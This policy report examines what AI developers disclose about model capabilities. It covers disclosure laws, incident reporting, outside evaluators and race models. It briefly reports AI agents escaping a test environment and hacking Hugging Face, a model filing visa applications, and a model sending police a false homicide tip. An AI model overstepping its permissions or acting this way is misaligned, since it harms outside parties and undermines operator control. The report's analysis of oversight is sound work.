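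The NSA is considering firmer rules that could require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses, and let the agency see significant findings first, according to Reuters. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. If the clearances became compulsory, they would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

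A government ban on publishing would face a serious constitutional challenge. The companies have said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat, which makes it hard for the government to show the immediate damage that Stewart's test requires. The government might have a better chance with rules about who may do the research, because courts have said much less about a right to conduct research than about a right to publish it.

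Congress could instead pass a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act that restricts certain AI discoveries from the moment they are made. Such a law would work poorly for mathematics. Knowing how to break a code may be enough for anyone with computers to do it, whereas building a nuclear weapon also requires rare material. Foreign researchers could also find and publish the same result. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A narrower law could cover only attacks on widely used encryption, expire after a fixed time, and pay companies for the delay. That would give defenders time to replace the encryption while leaving most research unrestricted.

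### What companies would choose to report

Developers told the government about their findings in 2026 without any known legal order. If doing so leads to a long pause, the next company may be less willing to tell. It could publish before officials have time to object, as Shamir and his colleagues did before their order arrived. It could report a finding without mentioning how much further its model might go. It could also stop testing models for codebreaking skill, which would leave defenders without a warning.

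A requirement to give the NSA a first look would be another reason for caution. The agency protects American systems but also breaks foreign codes, so it might want to keep a weakness secret to use it for spying. Its quick public warning in December is evidence that it did not put spying first this time, though the public can't tell whether it has disclosed everything it learned. Developers could also lose staff because of clearance rules. One of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers from other countries might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

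Secrecy orders would also make a developer's silence harder for investors to interpret. Suppose every developer knows its own capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the government forbids those above 90 to disclose theirs. Let *y* be the price investors put on silence. The silent developers are then the top tenth, who average 95, and those below *y*, who average *y*/2 and are hiding weak results. The price of silence is

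*y* = [0.1 × 95 + (*y*/100) × (*y*/2)] / [0.1 + *y*/100]

This gives a *y* of about 35. Without the order, almost every developer would disclose its results. With it, roughly a third of developers can hide weak results by staying silent, because investors can't distinguish them from developers that the government has silenced. If the government announced which developers were under an order, the others could no longer hide weak results, but rivals and foreign spies would learn which developers to investigate.

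## What must developers disclose by law, and what can they still withhold?

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to reveal what their models can do. A company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no duty to tell the public unless the behavior leads to a data breach or another harm that existing law covers (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). California, New York and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the largest developers, while the US federal government relies on voluntary agreements and pressure.

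| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | US executive order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force, but voluntary |
| Who reports | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers that agree to |
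| To whom | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and the Department of Financial Services | Mainly the EU's AI Office | The federal government |
| Trigger | A release, a serious incident or a quarterly date | Much the same | Large-scale training, a release or a serious incident | A planned release |
| Internal models | Covered through risk summaries | Covered in a similar way | Covered by the code, unclear under the act | Only shortly before release |
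| What stays confidential | Trade secrets, incident reports, internal-use summaries | Trade secrets and security details | Most of what the AI Office receives | Details of the framework itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### California and New York

SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to publish evidence about those safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says the aim is to gather evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary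 of its catastrophic risk assessments. It can leave out its training methods and any capability that it doesn't connect to a disaster on that scale.

The law also covers internal models. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", normally every three months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Journalists can't obtain these summaries or incident reports through public records requests, according to a bill digest published by CalMatters. A developer may therefore tell the state about a dangerous internal model without telling the public, but the law forbids it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk to either.

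Incidents can also reveal what an unreleased model can do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the events that qualify involve death, injury or a catastrophe. State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. As of late November, no AI breakout had clearly qualified, Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*.

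New York's law and a similar one in Illinois will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours in January 2027. Both use essentially the same definition of a reportable event, so events will still rarely qualify. New York may go further later, because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

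The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes from July to September 2026.

### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Officials can therefore learn about a model before its release, but they won't know how capable it will be.

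Most of the act's other duties apply to models on the EU market, and the text is unclear about whether they cover a model that a company uses only internally. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the act. According to the guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the code does require plans and reports on the risks of internal use, as do the California and New York laws. The guide offers a single reporting format for all three. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

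Developers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face attack, but the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission says cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding.

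The possible fine is large enough to give developers a reason to report even doubtful cases. For a company whose annual revenue equaled Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion.

### What Washington asks for

President Trump's June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and a developer that doesn't plan to release a model has nothing to submit. But the government made Anthropic withdraw two models that month, and a Lawfare article in October called the result a "de facto" licensing system. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell what developers have agreed to show the government.

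Officials went further in October, soon after Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On October 9 Anthropic gave the task force details of several incidents in which models had misused outside systems during testing. A model had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, and an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The task force replied that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

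This demand has little legal force of its own. The task force's statement cited no law and named no penalty. It referred to an agreement with the leading developers, and Trump has called the accord their executives signed in September "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle advanced AI.

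A developer that ignores the task force could still lose government contracts or face another export control order. Lying to the task force would be riskier than staying silent, because knowingly making a false statement to federal officials is a crime.

The day after the meeting, three federal agencies, including the NSA, published voluntary guidance that defines incidents much more broadly than the state laws do. It counts as a "control incident" any case where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near-misses. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the visa applications fit the definition of a control incident. American developers are therefore legally required to report very few of the many incidents that the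 guidance asks them to report.

### Employees who report concerns

Employees can tell the authorities about dangers their company has not reported. *SB 53* protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

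These protections don't cover an engineer with a different job, an employee who goes to a journalist, or somebody who reveals that the company is hiding a valuable capability that poses no catastrophic danger. California's general labor law covers more employees, but mainly when they report a suspected violation of the law. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they also protect contractors and former employees.

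Whistleblower protection makes hiding a dangerous model riskier because officials are more likely to find out. It may also lead a company to tell fewer employees about its most sensitive work.

### How reporting rules change incentives

If a legal duty begins only when a model is released, a developer can postpone it by keeping the model internal. California's quarterly summaries only partly solve this problem, because a developer could send one the day before its staff start using a new model and not owe another for three months. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. On that schedule, the public would have heard about the model before the state received a summary covering it.

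*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This would remove the delay, but developers would have to judge which models qualify.

A legal duty triggered by a test result can discourage testing. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that a test will reveal a dangerous capability, and expects the security and reporting that would follow to cost $50 million. The expected cost of testing is then $10 million plus the cost of the test itself. If the developer values the information at less than that total, it is better off not testing.

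SB 53 leaves developers some room to avoid testing because it asks for summaries of the assessments they have made. A developer must follow its own published framework, but it decides what testing to promise in it. Avoiding tests would be harder if the law required a standard test and publication of the score, whether high or low.

Rules triggered by incidents can similarly reward poor monitoring, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. An Anthropic model sent the false homicide tip in July, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September. The Justice Department issued guidance on December 3 that may help counter this incentive. Prosecutors will use it to judge companies' compliance programs, and officials highlighted real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence*.

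In Ding's model, advanced laboratories report more when reporting is confidential because they have less to fear from rivals. But a developer may also fear whoever receives the report. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and when the company knew would be valuable to a regulator, plaintiff or prosecutor.

GovAI wants governments to try out safe harbors, which limit how officials can use a report against the company that filed it. The Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. But if the protection is too broad, a careless company could report a failure mainly to avoid punishment for it.

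### Proposals to close the gaps

GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The proposal would also require independent investigations of the most serious cases and specify which records developers must keep. With these changes, the law would cover events like the Hugging Face attack.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers dangerous capabilities that have not yet caused an incident. It borrows from the way security researchers report software flaws. Developers and others who find evidence of such a capability would tell a central coordinator, which would pass important reports to the government agencies and companies best placed to prepare defenses. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they told the government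 about weaknesses in encryption, but they had no such coordinator.

In June 2025, METR proposed that developers publicly share more about their training and their internal models' capabilities, even for models they don't release. Its later *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes what evaluators should look for inside a developer: past incidents, whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating the company's own research. The last of these is among the hardest to publish, because rivals and foreign governments would also like to know it.

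Anthropic has begun to allow outside assessments of this kind. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). The terms of publication also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier assessment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes' *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it made no redactions.

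For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could reveal that it had done so and whether the missing information mattered. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a review is more informative than a company's assessment of itself, but an evaluator that depends on voluntary access has a reason not to upset the company that grants it.

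GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it is preparing to do embedded evaluations.

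Some information might still reach only the evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on their private judgment because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor can check a company's accounts against accepted standards, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what the standards should be. If the evidence is public, other researchers can challenge that decision.

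### Cost, leaks and misuse by government

Embedded evaluators and detailed reports take up staff time, and a broad duty to report near-misses could leave officials with too many minor events to review. California and New York spare smaller companies some of this work by reserving several duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue, but this leaves gaps in disclosure. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm. A developer may never learn how people use its models after downloading them, so Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting.

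Reports can also leak, and a coordinator that collected evidence of dangerous capabilities from every developer would be an attractive target for spies. METR acknowledged in a 2025 proposal that disclosure could expose competitive secrets or discourage companies from looking for risks. It suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to a summary by PulseAugur.

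*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) examines a commitment by sixteen developers to publish information about how they manage risk. They may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but they should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. The commitment is voluntary, and a developer can interpret the exception broadly.

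A government might also use what it learns against the developer or for its own secret purposes. The October guidance invites companies to share incidents with the NSA, which also spies on foreign networks. Other officials could use evidence of a powerful internal model to justify restricting or taking over the company. Developers have less to fear from California's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't spy or control exports. But *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate advanced AI, and without that expertise the state can't easily tell when a report leaves something out.

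## Which incentives win as capability becomes strategically decisive?

Disclosure laws leave developers a lot of choice, and they may choose differently as the stakes rise. A better model today brings its developer a few months of extra sales, but a strategically decisive capability would bring a lasting advantage, so the developer would lose far more by revealing how it works. The incentive to hide methods therefore grows fastest. Whether developers also hide how capable their models are will depend mostly on how long they need outside funding.

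### How each incentive changes

| Incentive for a company | As the stakes rise | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting investors | Grows | The prize is larger and each new model needs more computing power |
| Winning customers | Shrinks | The same chips may be worth more doing research |
| Recruiting | Shrinks | AI does more of the research, though a few key people may matter more |
| Influencing government | Grows, then may reverse | Officials listen to a company with powerful AI, but may also want to control it |
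| Discouraging rivals | Depends on the lead | A large gap discourages a rival, and a small one spurs it on |
| Preventing copying | Grows | The company has a more valuable lead to lose |
| Avoiding regulation or a takeover | Grows | Governments have more reason to step in |
| Avoiding public alarm | Grows | People have more to fear |

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) suggests that companies may race to be first even when they fear their own technology. It models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. A company in that position would still want to protect its lead, and would have reason to hide how it got there.

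### A hypothetical developer

Suppose a developer can announce a new capability or keep it internal, and its lead over rivals is worth *V*. Announcing would bring in customers and recruits worth $6 billion, whatever the size of *V*. It would also bring cheaper funding worth 5% of *V*, but copying and faster rivals would cost 6% of *V*, and a higher risk of government control would cost another 2%. With these invented numbers, announcing benefits the developer when *V* is small and hurts it when *V* is large.

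| Effect of announcing | Lead worth $50 billion | Lead worth $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and recruits | +$6 billion | +$6 billion |
| Cheaper funding | +$2.5 billion | +$50 billion |
| Copying and faster rivals | −$3 billion | −$60 billion |
| Government control | −$1 billion | −$20 billion |
| Total | +$4.5 billion | −$24 billion |

The total in billions of dollars is

6 + 0.05*V* − 0.08*V* = 6 − 0.03*V*

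which changes sign when the lead is worth $200 billion. If customers and recruits were worth only $1.5 billion, the sign would change at $50 billion. If the developer depended more on investors, and cheaper funding was worth 7% of the lead, it would change at $600 billion. At 8% or more, announcing would always pay. Higher stakes favor secrecy only if the losses from disclosure grow faster than the gains.

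The developer can also announce the result and hide the method. If hiding the method cut the loss to copying and faster rivals from 6% of the lead to 2%, the net gain from announcing would be 6 + 0.01*V*, which is positive however high the stakes.

### Will developers still need customers, staff and investors?

Some people who expect AI to take over AI research think developers will then have much less reason to be open. If AI agents can do the work of most researchers, a company no longer needs a famous product to attract thousands of applicants. It can stop chasing new users and devote the computing power that would have served them to research. It could pay its bills by selling weaker models, or by giving a few rich clients, such as trading firms, limited access to strong ones. If a government considered the project vital, it might pay for it directly.

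The usual reply is that computing power costs too much. AI agents replace some salaries with computing bills. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list prices, but training new models costs extra.

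*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time a developer would save by dropping its customers. The paper models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that puts 50% of its computing power into making its AI more capable, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers gets through this period in 18 months. If it moved the customers' share to capability research, it would lose its sales but finish in 14.6 months, about three and a half months sooner.

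Computing power doubles every six months in Gan's model, so the laboratory would also need eight times as much by the end of the 18 months. Few companies could pay for that without customers or investors. But Gan leaves sales revenue out of the laboratories' goals, so the model can't show whether they would make this trade.

A company that needs investors can show some of them an internal model in confidence instead of disclosing it publicly. A developer that has already paid for its data centers could also need little new funding during a burst of progress that lasts only a few months. The need for money is therefore a good reason to expect some disclosure in the years before AI starts to take over research, and a weaker one after that.

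### Is a race safer when rivals know each other's progress?

In the example above, the rival's response was a fixed cost. Race models work out how rivals respond, and what that does to safety.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

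If every team can see every other team's capability, the best team wins, but it takes more risk when the second-best is close behind. If it leads by Δ, it sets its safety level at

*s* = Δ / *e*

or at 1 if that is lower. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, the winner takes no risk.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes unlikely when capabilities vary widely. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

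| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1), capability matters a lot (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (*e* = 0.5), capability matters less (*μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both cases, the risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that state, because nobody knew which approaches would work. Today's developers test their own models, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Knowing a rival's progress raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second. The paper also notes that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

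In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck. Their two competitors are states, and if *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are the states' scores, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) / [e^(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) + e^(*mk*<sub>2</sub>)]

A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 55% of the time when decisiveness (*m*) is 2, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20.

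Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to win. The second effect is strongest when a small lead is enough to win. In one numerical example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge if *m* is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above.

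A strategically decisive capability would raise enmity, because losing to a rival that held it would hurt more. It would not necessarily raise *m*, which depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. But if AI began to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few weeks could grow into a large one, and both enmity and *m* would probably rise. In these two models, news of a close rival does the most harm when both are high.

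### Hidden progress and mutual restraint

Armstrong and colleagues' teams and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's states make their choices once. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond. Each earns profits in proportion to

e^(*αA* − *βB*)

where *A* is its own released capability, *B* is its rival's, and *α* is larger than *β*. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the more capable released model is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits for good.

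Suppose the companies agree to develop at speed *g*. Each keeps to the agreement as long as its rival appears to comply, and races forever if it sees a violation. A company that secretly speeds up keeps the lead it builds during the deployment lag, but once its rival notices, both race and face the risk of disaster. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more tempting.

Suppose *g* is half of top speed, the companies discount future profits by 10% a year, and the risk of disaster is 5% a year whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If a year of full-speed work raises a company's profits by 65% and cuts its rival's by 34%, then under the model's equations the agreement holds only when each company can see the other's progress within about nine months. With higher stakes, where a year's work raises a company's profits by 123% and cuts its rival's by 51%, the limit falls to about five months.

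Greater danger has the opposite effect. If the risk is 6% a year instead of 5%, the nine-month limit rises to about 17 months. Above 25% a year, the agreement can hold however long the lag is, while below 4% it can't hold at all. Hidden progress therefore does more damage to an agreement if rising stakes mainly increase the profits from winning, and less if they mainly increase the shared danger. Even when an agreement could hold, each company may race because it expects the other to.

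Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. They also assume that a model poses no danger until it is released, although AI agents have already escaped from a developer's test environment.

### What if companies share their methods?

Gan's model covers a much stronger form of openness. Three laboratories race for a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning, and each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule slowed capability research at all three to the pace that was best for the group, they would finish in 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

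Gan finds that the laboratories would slow to this pace without a rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. They would advance together, so none could get ahead. Extra research by one laboratory would also advance everyone's AI a little and add a little to everyone's danger, so that laboratory could no longer keep the whole benefit of speed while bearing only part of the risk.

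Real publication would fall well short of this. A laboratory that published its findings three months late would have a three-month head start, which in Gan's model improves its odds against each rival by about a quarter. Laboratories could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%.

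### Why the models disagree

| Model | What rivals learn | How they can respond | Effect of openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each other's capability | Choose a safety level once | Usually more dangerous when enmity is high |
| Emery-Xu, Park and Trager | Each other's capability | Choose a safety level once, with luck affecting who wins | Safer unless small leads settle the race |
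| Fudenberg and Koh | Each other's speed | Keep pacing or start to race | Makes restraint easier |
| Gan | Each other's methods | Use them immediately | Removes the reason to race |

A rival can use a disclosed method to catch up, but a benchmark score only shows it how far behind it is. Bostrom's argument that openness would leave the leader no time for safety work assumes that others are still trying to overtake it. In Gan's model, no one can overtake anyone else. Companies can also use information about speed to enforce an agreement, but without one they may just learn from it that a rival is close.

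If these models are right, publishing impressive scores while hiding methods could be the worst choice in a close race, because it gives rivals a reason to hurry and still leaves each company able to pull ahead. It is also the policy that most benefited the hypothetical developer described above.

None of the four models lets a company decide for itself how much to reveal. If one company published all its methods while the others published nothing, it would lose its lead and the others could keep racing. Companies would have to become open together and have a way to check that none of them was withholding anything.

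### What OpenAI and Anthropic reveal

OpenAI has published a lot about AI that does AI research, a subject on which we might expect developers to say little if they were already hiding decisive progress. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title as the November one, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It says the public needs to know how AI is driving research inside the companies to have a say in how AI develops.

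According to the November report, OpenAI's agents in October completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A company that only wanted to impress investors could have left out the 25% figure.

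These numbers don't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. For example, the September report found that the research staff ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this ratio measures how long the agents ran, not how much they discovered.

There is better evidence about Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as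 fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

On METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

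Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help, could be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation, and it extends a trend that METR could measure only roughly, at one company.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This fits the prediction that a developer near a decisive capability will reveal roughly how fast it is moving but hide how it is doing so. But outsiders can't check whether every redaction was necessary, and hiding the evidence makes the conclusions harder to dispute.

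In August, Anthropic publicly reported a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In the private version, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement was defensible, but it could have left readers with too low an estimate.

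### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

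An executive loses little by calling for a slowdown, and critics warn that government intervention could protect the leading companies from competition. Still, Amodei could sincerely want everyone to slow down while his own company speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can race even when both would prefer to slow down together, because neither gains by slowing down alone. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint also does limited good. If one of the three laboratories slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%.

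The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on September 29 doesn't solve this problem. It commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and it doesn't require the companies to publish audit results. Gan therefore expects it to make development safer without slowing the race.

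A speed limit would need much better measurement. METR published its findings a week after finishing its work at Anthropic, well within the limits in Fudenberg and Koh's example. But it thought the true speedup could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The top of that range is more than twice the bottom, so an evaluator with that much uncertainty couldn't reliably tell whether a company was keeping a promise to go at half speed. Every major competitor would also have to let evaluators in, because a company that learned nothing about its rivals would have little reason to hold back.

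### States

Governments reveal capabilities mainly to deter enemies, and deterrence becomes more valuable as the stakes rise. Hiding an unfinished project also becomes more valuable, because a rival that fears losing for good has more reason to copy or sabotage it. A state may therefore want to keep a decisive project secret until it works and reveal it once rivals can no longer stop it.

Nuclear fission research shows how rising stakes can end openness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. US scientists started concealing theirs around 1940, as a bomb began to look more achievable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager attribute this to the technology becoming more strategically decisive. But war had also broken out in Europe, which would have been a reason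 for secrecy even if the physics had stayed uncertain.

The researchers also use the missile and space races to illustrate how states respond to a rival's claims. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers suggest that the United States might have held back if Soviet leaders had proved their claims, but the Soviet Union had no such lead.

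The Soviet Union did prove that it could launch a satellite when it put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later. In the model, a public demonstration speeds up a rival that is close behind and discourages one that is far behind. The satellite and missile cases are hard to separate because the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the Soviet missile. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without starting a race, but few of its neighbors could have joined one.

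These cases suggest that a state should reveal a large lead and hide a small one. But if a state follows this rule, rivals can take its silence to mean that its lead is small. The state also needs to know how far ahead it is, which is difficult if its rivals are hiding their progress too.

Simulation games give some idea of how companies and governments might behave together. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies. Companies usually stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments kept reacting to the previous generation of AI, and someone stole model weights or research secrets in almost every game. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time.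 The findings are better for suggesting possibilities than for forecasting, because they come from the memories of three people who ran the games and the players had much less to lose than real officials and executives.

A government can change a company's incentives. It could pay for computing power, so the company would no longer have to impress investors, or demand secrecy as a condition of its support. US officials reportedly asked developers to limit their cryptography research, even though publishing new attacks had been good advertising. If officials came to see AI research itself as decisive, they could ask developers to limit that too, which would affect their main business.
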